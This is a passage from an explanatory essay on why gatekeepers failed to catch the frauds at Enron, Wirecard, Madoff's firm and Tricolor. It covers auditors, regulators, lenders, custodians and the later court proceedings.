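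It still found that the board had known a great deal. When the Finance Committee considered the first Raptor in May 2000, the company secretary wrote on the presentation, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." The hedge would protect Enron's reported profit but leave the company with the economic risk. The presentation listed a fall in Enron's share price among the risks. In April 2001 the committee saw a chart that Winokur had requested. It showed that Enron might have to hand over roughly 35 million shares for three of the Raptors if its stock fell from about $60 to $40. No director claimed that anyone had misled the board about Whitewing.

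The directors deserve some allowance for hindsight, because a five-page presentation is easier to interpret after a bankruptcy than in the middle of a long agenda, and the senators had the company's internal emails. But the secretary's note dates from the meeting, and several of the directors were experts in finance.

These findings also complicate the reliance explanation. If the directors knew that the hedge was only an accounting device, they were relying on Andersen to say that it was acceptable, not to discover what it was. Andersen, in turn, knew about Fastow's conflict of interest and relied on the board to say that it was acceptable. Causey, Buy and Skilling were supposed to check whether Enron was getting a fair price, but none of them thought that was his job.

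Only the SEC, FERC and, to some extent, the rating agencies were unaware of the problems simply because they assumed someone else had looked. The directors were a mixed case, because they accepted risks they had heard about and left the remaining questions to others. For Andersen and the arranging banks, relying on others was at most a convenience. A letter from a bank would have exposed Harrow's missing 100 million, but it would have exposed little at Enron. People who could have acted already had much of the damaging evidence, in approval sheets with blank signature lines and in emails between partners who agreed with one another.

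## Wirecard: the missing €1.9 billion and the parties that could have checked it

In Wirecard's collapse, unlike Enron's, the central question was whether money was in a bank account, which a bank could answer in one line. The company, based near Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites. Investors valued it at €24 billion at its peak in 2018, and it was part of the DAX, Germany's main share index. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trustee accounts in Asia probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. The audit firm EY had given Wirecard's financial statements clean opinions for close to a decade.

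Wirecard put the missing sum at €1.9 billion, and most later reports repeat that figure. The German news agency dpa reported €1.7 billion in December 2026 without explaining the difference.

### The business Wirecard claimed to have

When someone pays by card, a firm called an acquirer collects the money from the card network and passes it to the shop, minus a fee. In countries where Wirecard had no licence to do this, it claimed to work through local partners, an arrangement it called third-party acquiring. It recorded most of this business through three firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. On paper, they brought in half of its revenue and all of its profits.

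Wirecard's supervisory board, the body that oversees a German company's managers, later hired the audit firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) sets out how the money supposedly moved:

1. Wirecard referred a shop to a partner, which processed the shop's card payments.
2. Every quarter the partner emailed Wirecard a statement of the payments and fees. Wirecard recorded the whole fee as revenue and the partner's commission as a cost, so the partner owed it the difference.
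3. The partner paid most of this debt into an account that a trustee, an outside firm, held on Wirecard's behalf.
4. The money stayed there as security, because Wirecard had promised to cover the partner's losses, for instance when customers disputed purchases and got their money back.
5. Wirecard counted the trustee's balance as its own cash.

The promise to cover losses gave Wirecard an ordinary commercial explanation for why its largest profits never reached its own bank accounts. The security also grew roughly in step with the partners' revenue, so more money could be held outside Wirecard's own bank statements as the business appeared to do better.

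In 2019 the *Financial Times* published a series of articles based on internal documents and whistleblowers' accounts. According to one spreadsheet, a single partner handled €4.2 billion of card payments in 2016 and earned Wirecard more profit than the rest of the €62 billion it processed that year. The newspaper also looked into 34 customers whose payments had supposedly gone through a partner. Eight had shut down by the time their names appeared in the 2017 records, and another 15 had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the 34 names were only labels, each covering hundreds of genuine merchants.

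The judges now trying Wirecard's former managers have also looked for the business. In September 2026, the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said they had found no sign that it existed, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess*.

### What EY accepted as proof

Wirecard's bookkeepers updated the trustee account balances every quarter from a letter in which the trustee stated a total for each Wirecard company but listed no transactions. They adjusted the books to the new total in a single entry rather than recording each payment into the accounts. The trustee also confirmed its balances to EY. KPMG later compared those confirmations with the books and found no discrepancies, but it was unlikely to find any because both sets of figures came from the trustee.

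The trustee did not hold the money itself. Wirecard said it was at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The trustee's letter to EY resembled a third-party confirmation because it came from an outsider, but it was only evidence of what the trustee said the bank was holding. Wirecard could not show KPMG the trustee's own accounts or any assessment of the trustee's reliability.

For several years EY did not ask OCBC, the Singapore bank, for crucial account information, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). Fortune (2020) reported that OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. If that is right, a direct reply from OCBC would have contradicted the trustee's letters in any year EY asked for one.

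The most detailed examination of these audits is by Martin Wambach, an auditor whom the German parliament (Bundestag) appointed as special investigator for its Wirecard inquiry. His team searched 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 emails. He delivered his report on 16 April 2021 and later added two supplements. The inquiry committee classified all three documents as secret because they drew heavily on EY's confidential papers, according to an order of the Federal Court of Justice (BGH). Journalists therefore reported his findings from leaks before the public could read the documents.

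Wambach found that in the audits for 2014 to 2016, EY had missed signs of fraud and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions. In the 2018 audit, it had apparently tested the partner revenue "only indirectly through balance confirmations by the TPAs [the partners] and the trustee". He thought EY should have examined the payment systems of two partners, Senjo and Al Alam, and that inconsistencies in the confirmations could have raised its suspicions. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* quotes these passages. He also listed warning signs that EY could have seen without access to the partners. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released* reports that Wirecard was unusually close to its Asian partners, and that its margins on their business were high and rising even though it added less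 value there than in its core business.

EY at first acted on its doubts. On 16 March 2017 it told Wirecard that some revenue from 2015 and 2016 lacked adequate proof and that it might have to qualify its opinion, adding a reservation that investors would see. It repeated the warning on 29 March but issued a clean opinion on 5 April. These dates come from a Federal Court judgment reprinted by the German auditors' chamber, WPK (2026). The audit had raised about 20 issues, several with a substantial effect on the accounts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard audits faulted by German parliament investigator*.

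If forged papers had deceived EY from the start, it would have had no reason to threaten a reservation in its audit opinion. So at the end of March, EY either received new evidence or accepted less than it had asked for. Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sued EY for its files to find out which. EY argued that professional rules protected its internal working papers, as FINANCE's *EY muss Einsicht in Wirecard-Akten gewähren* explains. In December 2025 the Federal Court largely sided with Jaffé.

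Meanwhile, EY's forensic specialists had been investigating some of the same questions on Wirecard's instructions, along with the purchase of a company at an allegedly inflated price. Wirecard's managers stopped the investigation in 2018. When a client stops an inquiry into its own accounts, that is a red flag for its auditor, but EY went on to approve the 2018 accounts as well.

EY had also advised on how to present the partner business. The Bundestag committee found a paper in which EY proposed recording the whole fee as revenue, according to a translation by European Investors. Suppose a shop pays a fee of €3 and the partner keeps €1. Wirecard would report revenue of €3 and a cost of €1, instead of revenue of €2. Its profit would be €2 either way. The advice made Wirecard look larger without raising its profit, so it does not explain the missing cash. But it shows, as the committee concluded,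 that EY understood the business well enough to know what to test. The committee wrote that EY had "seriously neglected" essential procedures.

### What KPMG could not verify

The supervisory board hired KPMG on 31 October 2019, two weeks after the *Financial Times* published a batch of internal documents. KPMG set a stricter standard than that of an annual audit and planned to trace payments back to their origin. It asked for statements from the bank that held the trustee accounts, and considered these statements "absolutely necessary". But in the same quarter the trustee ended its contract with Wirecard and, according to Wirecard, stopped answering requests.

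| Evidence about the partner business | Who supplied it | What it was worth to KPMG |
|---|---|---|
| Balance letters for the trustee accounts, 2016 to 2018 | The first trustee | The only support for about €1 billion of payments |
| Bank statements for those accounts | Nobody | None |
| Statements from Wirecard Bank | A subsidiary of Wirecard | Confirmed €85 million of payments from two partners |
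| Partners' statements and balance confirmations | The partners | Covered dealings between Wirecard and the partner, but not the card payments themselves |
| Real names behind the 34 customer labels, 2016 to 2018 | Nobody | None |
| More than 200 million records of card payments for December 2019 | A Wirecard computer system | Matched the partners' totals to within 0.017 percent |
| Letters from two further banks, March 2020 | EY, as scans | KPMG could not judge whether they were reliable |

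The two sets of figures for December 2019, covering two hundred million records, matched. KPMG wrote that it had so far seen nothing to raise significant doubts about the data, though it had not yet compared the records with money received or asked any shops to confirm their sales. If the judges are right that the business did not exist, the figures matched because people on the same side had prepared both sets, and the large number of records did not make the match better evidence.

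Wirecard also told KPMG that there were no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners before 2018. But on 23 April 2020, four days before KPMG reported, EY provided minutes for 2016 and 2017. KPMG did not test the authenticity of anything it received that late.

Meanwhile, in December 2019, the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. Wirecard had appointed an Asian law firm as the new trustee on the first trustee's recommendation, but its management board formally approved the appointment only in February 2020. KPMG received electronic copies of the new account statements, which named the law firm but not Wirecard. They showed an opening deposit of €1,000 in each account, followed by a second payment on 16 December.

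KPMG's investigators went to the Philippines, where an employee at a branch of one bank told them on 4 March 2020 that the bank held the balances for Wirecard. Both banks then sent EY letters, dated 16 and 17 March, naming Wirecard companies as the owners. The balances at one of the banks were €1,000 lower than the statements implied, and KPMG was told that this was because the opening deposit belonged to the law firm. A less demanding checker might have accepted this evidence and stopped there.

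KPMG still wanted each bank's responsible department to write to it directly, because a branch employee and a scanned letter can both be part of the fraud. Looking up the address of Harrow's bank independently is the same precaution. The pandemic delayed the replies, and KPMG finished without them. It concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed.

Each firm also knew only part of what the other knew. EY gave KPMG documents and explained its audit work, but KPMG told EY nothing about the progress of its investigation, because KPMG reported only to the supervisory board.

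### The question that ended the company

Wirecard presented KPMG's failure to find proof as a favourable result. On 28 April 2020, Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) told investors that KPMG had identified no incriminating evidence of false accounts. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) claimed that the partner revenue had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts", and listed the balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee among the evidence. The claim was misleading about KPMG's findings but fairly accurate about EY's past audits, since EY had accepted those confirmations.

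EY had not yet signed the accounts for 2019. It needed evidence that the two Philippine banks held €1.9 billion for Wirecard, and this time the banks themselves answered, disowning the documents EY had seen. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence and that there were signs of spurious confirmations. Four days later Wirecard's management board conceded that the money probably did not exist. BTW Media points out that these admissions by the company did not establish who had created the false records.

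Wirecard filed for insolvency about a week after the first announcement. EY deserves some credit for refusing to sign, and it was the only gatekeeper whose refusal ended the matter. But it based that refusal on a kind of evidence it could have sought from OCBC years earlier.

### How far forgery excuses EY

EY says it was the victim of an elaborate, collusive fraud and that its auditors worked professionally and in good faith. There is real support for this. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the prosecution's case, and dpa describes him as central to building a web of shell companies. Wirecard's former chief accountant admitted forging documents for KPMG's investigation, according to *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents for KPMG special audit* (2022), an article reposted by Media Dragon. The documents concerned a €50 million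 payment that had supposedly come from a trustee account, and police found that EY had received them too. The accountant denies taking part in the wider fraud.

The forgery defence is strongest for early 2020, when even investigators who travelled to a bank branch were told a false story. It is much weaker for 2016 to 2018, when EY could have written to OCBC. Födisch has said in court that EY could have acted differently and that the fraud would then have come out more than a year earlier.

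Whether particular bank letters were forged also matters less than EY's defence suggests. A Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated its assets, and found that it could do so without finally deciding whether the letters were forged.

In 2020 the German audit regulator, APAS, told prosecutors that EY might have committed crimes, but stressed that this view was preliminary. In 2023 APAS fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed ones, according to Reuters' *German regulator hands EY 2-year audit ban over Wirecard scandal*. Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits* reported that APAS also sanctioned five current and former EY auditors. People who knew the details told the *Financial Times* that APAS had found the audits at least negligent and in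 some cases grossly negligent, but had not established criminal intent. EY appealed against the penalties, then dropped the appeal in March 2024, saying that it disagreed with some findings but wanted to end the proceedings.

The lack of a finding of intent counts against the idea that EY knowingly approved false accounts in return for fees, but it does not rule out the unconscious bias towards a client that Laby described. Either that bias or a persuasive forgery could explain why EY backed down in the spring of 2017, and outsiders cannot tell which without EY's files.

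German law would also cap EY's liability at €4 million unless EY had acted with intent, according to the *Financial Times*. With a cap that low, an auditor's main incentive to stay honest is its reputation. EY lost many large German clients after 2020, but only after the fraud had come out.

### BaFin, FREP and the gap between them

BaFin, the German financial regulator, supervised Wirecard Bank but not the group that owned it. Germany's finance ministry explained this after the collapse and said that large payment companies should generally fall under financial supervision. BaFin and a Bavarian district government also disputed which of them had been responsible for money-laundering controls at the parent company.

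BaFin might have found warning signs by looking at Wirecard Bank alone. A Bundestag paper (2021) cites findings that the bank had lent money to Senjo, a borrower with poor credit that was also one of the partners behind Wirecard's profits. It also cites criticism of the bank's customer checks and of how many people sat on the supervisory boards of both the bank and the group.

BaFin and the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private organisation, shared the supervision of Wirecard's published accounts. FREP examined companies first. BaFin could ask FREP to examine a particular company, but could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, assessed both bodies in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020).

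FREP examined Wirecard's accounts for 2014, which it had chosen by rotation. ESMA thought FREP should have concentrated on matters central to Wirecard's business, such as money owed by customers, and should have been more sceptical of the company's answers to press and whistleblower allegations. FREP chose not to examine the accounts for 2015 to 2017, despite warnings in the international media, and BaFin did not ask it to. In 2019 BaFin asked FREP to examine the half-year accounts for 2018. Neither body extended the examination to the partner business until October, although the press had questioned that business early in the year.

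ESMA found that FREP and BaFin both had enough skilled people and had put adequate resources into the case, although critics often blamed FREP's small staff. If ESMA was right, a larger FREP might have overlooked the same articles.

ESMA's description of how BaFin and FREP worked together recalls the two American agencies that each left Enron's wind farms to the other. BaFin needed substantial doubts to take over from FREP, and it could not form them without knowing in detail what FREP had found. But BaFin did not ask precisely enough, and FREP did not tell it. Confidentiality rules also blocked some exchanges, and the two bodies had different ideas of who should deal with suspected fraud.

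This chain produced little, even in FREP's last steps. After the collapse, Matthias Hauer, a member of parliament, quoted FREP's own statement in the Bundestag. According to Hauer (2020), *Rede zum Fall Wirecard am 02.07.2020*, FREP had received KPMG's full report at the end of April, evaluated it, written to Wirecard again and evaluated the answers. He complained that anyone could read on page 16 that about €1 billion was missing. KPMG had written only that it lacked proof of payments of that size, but this was enough to show FREP that Wirecard's own answers could not settle the question.

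BaFin largely defended itself by saying that the law limited what it could do. It told ESMA that it could not fully follow two European guidelines on enforcing company accounts because it lacked powers and had to respect confidentiality. ESMA partly accepted such arguments. It thought both bodies might lack the power to demand the information they needed, from auditors among others, before they could report a suspected crime. Other failures had nothing to do with the law. BaFin's accounting team was unaware of relevant newspaper articles, even when Wirecard's share price had dropped sharply after them, and colleagues did not pass on complaints in time.

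BaFin was quicker to act against Wirecard's critics. In 2016 Zatarra Research published a report alleging fraud and money laundering. According to Landgraf, a journalist, BaFin investigated the people who wrote the report instead of its claims. One of them, Fraser Perring, was a short seller, an investor who borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In February 2019, after the first *Financial Times* articles on Singapore, BaFin banned new short positions in Wirecard's shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint naming two of the newspaper's journalists.

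A regulator has good reason to watch short sellers, who profit when bad news spreads and could be tempted to invent some. But that motive doesn't show whether their claims are true, just as Judge Cote would not treat the WorldCom chief executive's debts as evidence of false accounts. BaFin could have investigated both the short sellers and the claims against Wirecard at the same time. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' association, complained that ESMA's review had left out BaFin's handling of the newspaper's warnings. The review covered only the supervision of accounts, though ESMA noted in it that short selling and market abuse might also be relevant.

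Members of the BaFin team that gathered market intelligence had traded in Wirecard securities, and BaFin lacked information about the shares its employees held. ESMA also criticised BaFin for reporting to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting, though ESMA saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had interfered.

The Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry in October 2020, which published its final report in June 2021. According to Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021), the committee blamed EY and the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, whose ministry oversaw BaFin. Chancellor Angela Merkel, who had raised Wirecard's interests during a 2019 visit to China, testified that the company received no special treatment. By the time the report came out, parliament had agreed to reform accounting supervision.

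### The supervisory board and the lenders

The supervisory board could rely on EY's clean opinions until the autumn of 2019. It then hired KPMG, nine months after the *Financial Times* began its reports on Singapore. This was a sensible response to a warning sign, and the only step by any of Wirecard's overseers that led to a demand for bank evidence.

The supervisory board appointed KPMG to investigate but could not itself provide the access KPMG needed. KPMG depended on Wirecard's managers, who delivered some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews. KPMG wrote to the board about the considerable delay. It also asked the managers for a final letter vouching for the information they had supplied, but never received one. Wirecard said its management board kept no minutes, so the supervisory board could not have checked what managers told it against them. All of these facts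 were available before April 2020, and together they might have justified removing the managers before the investigation ended.

If the prosecution is right, Wirecard's lenders were a target of the fraud. dpa-AFX's *Urteil in Sicht* summarises the charge that managers invented revenue to obtain large bank loans and keep a loss-making group in business. The audited accounts showed high profits and a great deal of cash, which is what lenders hope to see.

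A lender who read the accounts carefully would still have missed the main problem, because Wirecard did not disclose details of the partner business until April 2020. But the lender could have asked, as with Harrow, why a company with so much cash needed to borrow. A lender who asked would have learned that a trustee held much of the money as security for someone else's losses. Wirecard could not withdraw this money freely, so even if all of it had existed, it would not have been readily available to repay a loan. KPMG doubted that accounting rules allowed Wirecard to call it cash.

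In 2018 Wirecard gave unsecured credit lines of €150 million and €100 million to two of the partners that supposedly produced its profits. KPMG saw no documented assessment of whether they could repay.

The insolvency estate holds about €650 million, far less than Wirecard owes ordinary creditors such as banks. In November 2025 the Federal Court ruled that deceived shareholders rank behind those creditors, so the shareholders can expect nothing from the estate, according to Haufe's *Wirecard*.

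### The trial and the suits against EY

The trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other former managers began in December 2022. Prosecutors put the damage at about €3 billion. Braun denies the charges and says that the partner business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, the board member for sales, diverted its profits without his knowledge. Marsalek fled to Russia shortly before the collapse. The judges have called Braun's theory speculation and said that extensive inquiries had turned up nothing to support it.

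German criminal courts must investigate the facts themselves even when a defendant has confessed, and must hear most of the evidence again in the courtroom, as The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* explains. As of 3 December 2026, the 298th day of the trial, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027. The date may slip, partly because Braun, who has been in custody since July 2020, wants to speak for a full day before the judges decide.

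Investors have mainly sought damages from EY because it can still pay. By February 2025 about 8,700 had sued and another 19,000 had registered claims, according to tagesschau's *Dämpfer für Zehntausende Wirecard-Kläger*. The claims come to as much as €8.5 billion, and EY calls them unfounded. That month Bavaria's highest civil court ruled that investors could not pursue EY in their joint test case, which covers only false information to the capital market. EY had written the audit opinions investors relied on, but Wirecard's managers had published them, so the opinions did not count as EY's statements to investors for the purposes of that case.

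The Federal Court upheld the ruling on 26 March 2026, according to the Bavarian court BayObLG (2025), though the press reported the decision only in October. Investors can still sue EY separately for breaching its duties as an auditor, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal*. To win, they must show that EY harmed them intentionally and in breach of basic moral standards. This is difficult after APAS failed to establish intent, although the courts are free to disagree with APAS. The claimants' lawyers, Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, maintain in *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026) that the evidence meets this test. They plan to revive the suspended suits and expect to conclude them in 2027.

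## Madoff and Tricolor: outside records that were not compared

Bernard Madoff told thousands of clients that he was buying shares for them, but a clearing agency he did not control could have shown that he was not. Similarly, EY did not ask a bank that could have confirmed whether Wirecard's missing balances existed. Tricolor, an American used-car dealer and lender that collapsed in September 2025, was harder to check because several lenders each held part of the evidence. Madoff pleaded guilty in 2009. Tricolor's founder, Daniel Chu, denies the charges and has not yet stood trial, though three of his former executives have pleaded guilty.

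### The shares Madoff said he owned

Madoff ran a genuine share-dealing firm on two floors of a Manhattan tower and a fraudulent advisory business on the floor below, according to *The Madoff Case*, an unsigned online history. He told advisory clients that he bought a basket of large American shares and limited their losses with put options, which gain value when the market falls. He said he paid for the puts by selling call options, which meant giving up gains above a certain level. Other investors use this strategy, but Madoff made no such trades for his clients. He ran a Ponzi scheme, using some clients' deposits to pay for others' withdrawals, and his staff produced statements of invented trades.

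Real share purchases would have left a record at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds shares for brokers and moves them between brokers' accounts. The SEC's Inspector General, H. David Kotz, whose office investigates the agency from inside, later compared DTC's records with what Madoff claimed in January 2005 (SEC Office of Inspector General, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff’s Ponzi Scheme*, 2009). Madoff claimed to hold about $2.5 billion of shares for a single client fund, but DTC held less than $18 million of such shares for his whole firm.

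A balance this small at DTC disproved the existence of the clients' shares, although a large one would not have proved it, because Madoff's dealing business used DTC too. In Senate testimony, Kotz (2009) said that his office had also obtained clearing data and records of orders from other outside bodies. The options were harder to trace because Madoff claimed to trade them privately with European firms, so an investigator would have had to write to each firm.

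### Why the SEC never obtained the record

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business between 1992 and 2008 and carried out three examinations and two investigations. In 1992 its examiners wanted DTC's records but asked Madoff for copies. This was the same mistake as accepting the PDF from Harrow's finance director.

Two later examinations overlapped. The SEC's Washington office opened one after a hedge fund manager complained in 2003, and its New York office opened the other after staff found worried emails at another investment firm in 2004. Neither team knew about the other until Madoff told one that the other already had the documents it was requesting. Both teams concentrated on front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price change, and so assumed that Madoff was trading.

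Each office nearly found out that he was not. The Washington team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's own supervisor, for trading data, but never sent it because the team thought the data would take too long to review. Madoff said that a certain financial institution cleared his trades, and a supervisor in New York asked it about activity for certain funds. According to the Inspector General's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*, the institution replied that there had been none in the period. The supervisor did not follow up, and the examiners said they never saw the reply.

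A follow-up SEC review (2009) blamed unreasonably long delays, poor or missing planning memos and the lack of a procedure for handling tips. Better coordination would have saved the two teams work and might have exposed contradictions in Madoff's answers. But most of their documents came from Madoff, so pooling them would have added little primary evidence.

The SEC's enforcement staff had their best chance to check Madoff's trades against outside records in May 2006, when he testified that the trades cleared through DTC and gave the staff his account number. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that Madoff later said he had thought it was "game over" and was "astonished" that nobody followed up. Kotz said that perhaps the investigation's "most egregious failure" was not verifying the trades with any independent third party. According to his report, quoted by Benefits Canada, the SEC would have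 "immediately realized" from DTC's records that Madoff was trading far less than he claimed. The staff also asked NASD whether Madoff held options on a particular date, learned that he held none, and took no further steps.

The SEC Office of Inspector General found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff or his family had influenced the staff's work, so payment does not explain the failure. Madoff's deception explains only part of it, because he had just given the staff what they needed to catch him. A senior SEC examiner told Kotz that someone stealing money would not hesitate to lie and create records, which is why an examiner needs outside verification.

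The SEC's staff relied mainly on Madoff, whom they were examining, rather than on another gatekeeper. Investors then relied on the SEC, because Madoff told those who hesitated that it had already examined him. The examinations had not verified any trades, but they helped him raise more money.

### Feeder funds and custodians

Much of the money reached Madoff through feeder funds, which collected it from investors and charged fees for placing it with him. In most funds one firm chooses the investments and another, the custodian, holds them, so an auditor can compare the manager's list with the custodian's. Madoff chose the trades and claimed to execute them and hold the shares, so a feeder fund's auditor who asked the custodian to confirm the assets was asking Madoff.

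The fund's auditor could also seek reassurance from the audit of Madoff's own firm. That audit came from Friehling & Horowitz, whose only active accountant, David Friehling, pleaded guilty in 2009 and admitted that he had not done proper audits.

European rules required some funds to appoint a bank as custodian. UBS took this role for Luxalpha, a Luxembourg fund, and an Irish subsidiary of HSBC took it for Thema International. Both banks delegated the safekeeping to Madoff's firm. An investor would have seen a large bank named as custodian, but what the bank knew about the shares came from Madoff. Both banks denied liability for the losses.

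Fees explain the feeder funds' failure better than the SEC's, since the funds' managers earned money for as long as their clients stayed invested. Outsiders could also see the warning signs. Kotz's office found that several private firms, which had no power to demand documents, had looked into Madoff's business and decided not to invest.

### How Tricolor borrowed

Tricolor sold used cars to people with poor credit or none, many of them immigrants, and lent them the money to buy. It had about 65 dealerships in four states and more than 60,000 outstanding loans when it failed, according to The Reynolds Center's *No credit, no problem* (2026). Its customers repaid over years, so Tricolor needed to borrow in the meantime. Octus' *Tricolor Implosion Creates First-of-Its-Kind Auto Loan Securitization Litigation With Industrywide Implications* (2026) describes how it did so:

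1. Tricolor sold its car loans to a company it had set up, which paid for them with a warehouse line, a short-term credit line secured on the loans.
2. Tricolor sent the lender regular borrowing base reports, which listed the loans that qualified as security. A loan whose customer had fallen too far behind did not qualify.
3. Once it had enough loans, Tricolor moved them into a trust, which sold bonds that it would repay from the customers' payments.
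4. The money from the bonds repaid the warehouse line, and Tricolor could borrow again.

Tricolor completed its 17th bond deal in June 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Tricolor*.

If a warehouse lender advances 80 cents for every dollar of qualifying loans, Tricolor could borrow $16,000 against a $20,000 car loan. If it also pledged that loan to a second lender on the same terms, it could borrow $32,000 in total. The car and the customer are real, and each lender's report looks correct on its own, so the double pledge shows up only when somebody compares the two reports.

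Prosecutors charged that Tricolor "repeatedly double-pledged the same collateral to multiple lenders", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tricolor Founder Chu Charged With Alleged Fraud, DOJ Says*. Investors in Tricolor's bonds say it often kept pledging loans to banks after selling them into bond deals, Banking Dive reported. By August 2025, Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025).

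Prosecutors say the scheme began in 2018 and involved more than double pledging. Cadwalader's *Money For Nothing* (2026), a law firm's summary of the indictment, describes staff editing payment dates so that overdue loans, including some Tricolor had already written off, seemed to qualify. When auditors came to test the reports, staff allegedly entered fake customer payments and changed the system's records of which lender held each loan. An auditor for one lender could then look up a loan in Tricolor's own system and find it assigned to that lender.

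### What each party was meant to verify

| Party | Its task | What investors or prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse lenders, including JPMorgan, Barclays and Fifth Third | Check that the listed loans qualified and covered the debt | They received detailed loan data and ignored warnings |
| Auditors of the borrowing base reports | Test the reports against Tricolor's loan and bank records | Tricolor gave auditors false records and obstructed the 2024 audit |
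| Tricolor, as servicer | Collect payments and report which customers were behind | It falsified the data |
| Wilmington Trust, custodian for the bond trusts | Verify that it held each signed loan contract and proof of title to the car | It failed to do so from 2018 to 2025 |
| Vervent, backup servicer | Take over collections if Tricolor failed | After the collapse it refused payments due from a reserve and overcharged for the handover |

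The custodian's document check was the most promising safeguard against double pledging. A signed original can be in only one vault, so a borrower cannot easily use the same loan twice if the custodian insists on both the original and the car's title for every loan. Requiring the title also guards against loans on cars that do not exist. Wilmington's contract weakened the protection somewhat by accepting evidence of an electronic filing in place of a paper title. M&T Bank, Wilmington's parent, says its subsidiary will "vigorously defend itself", according to American Banker's *M&T says Tricolor-related lawsuit could lead to losses*.

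Cadwalader's *Colorblind?* (2026) summarises the bond investors' case against the banks, which rested largely on two audits, from 2022 and 2024. The auditors allegedly found overdue loans listed as eligible and customer payments that they could not match to Tricolor's bank records. A large share of payments, nearly half according to Octus, had gone to the account for the wrong lender. In 2024 Tricolor's delays allegedly kept the auditor from finishing its test for double pledging, and the lenders did not follow the auditor's recommendation to investigate further.

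The banks called these findings "tangential discrepancies", which seems too dismissive if the investors' account is right. Delaying a test for double pledging does not prove that a borrower has double pledged, but it gives the lender good reason to insist on the result before lending more. Payments might also arrive in the wrong lender's account because two lenders have claims on the same loan, although careless bookkeeping could be the cause.

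The investors said that the banks wanted to keep their fees and needed each new bond deal to repay their warehouse lines. The banks answered that they had every reason to avoid a fraud because they always had large sums at risk. Each of the three later reported losses of more than $100 million. Those losses make it hard to believe that the banks knew the collateral was false. They are weaker evidence against the charge that the banks did not want to look, because a lender that expects to be repaid may still put off awkward questions to keep earning fees.

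The banks also denied that they owed the bond investors the investigation expected of underwriters at WorldCom. The Tricolor bonds were sold privately to large institutions, outside the registration system, and the offering documents warned that the banks did not vouch for the documents' accuracy. Any investor who relied on the banks to have checked the loans did so despite that warning. A federal judge dismissed the investors' suit on 10 June 2026, according to Finance News Network's *Former Tricolor COO Pleads Guilty Amidst Collapse*, so no trial has tested these allegations.

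One of the investors' allegations resembles the case of the SEC's two offices. They say that a separate JPMorgan team, hired to help Tricolor sell shares to the public in 2024, withdrew after learning that Tricolor's finance chief had been associated with an earlier accounting fraud. JPMorgan's bond team kept working with Tricolor.

### How the lenders found out

The investors credit the discovery to a junior analyst at a mezzanine lender, which is repaid after the main lender and so loses money sooner. In August 2025, lenders asked Tricolor why the balances on some loans it reported as current had not fallen, as they should when a customer pays every month. Chu allegedly answered that a fraudster would not be "so stupid" as to leave the balances unchanged.

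In a secretly recorded call on 17 August, prosecutors say, Chu worried that an auditor might ask staff to "pull this up on your screen". Tricolor's internal records would not have matched what it had told its lenders. He also discussed threatening to blame the banks for ignoring red flags, as lawyers had done after Enron, to win a better settlement. A borrower accused of fraud may gain from blaming its gatekeepers, as this alleged plan illustrates, but that doesn't mean the banks were careful.

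On 5 September JPMorgan gave notice that it was removing Tricolor as servicer, and other lenders followed. Tricolor filed for bankruptcy five days later, owing its largest lenders more than $900 million. The SEC's civil complaint *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold*, filed in August 2026, puts the principal still owed to bond investors at more than $945 million.

Jerome Kollar, the finance chief, and Ameryn Seibold, a finance executive, pleaded guilty in December 2025, and David Goodgame, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty in June 2026. Prosecutors unsealed an expanded indictment of Chu that same month, and he pleaded not guilty, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026). In August the judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge, running a criminal enterprise, according to Law360's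 *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*. On 20 November the judge excluded some of Chu's message threads because agents had searched too broadly, but found no bad faith and allowed other evidence from the searches, according to Steptoe's *When a Responsive Text Does Not Make the Entire Thread Responsive* (2026). The trial is due to start on 25 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Federal Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing on Motion to Suppress* (2026).

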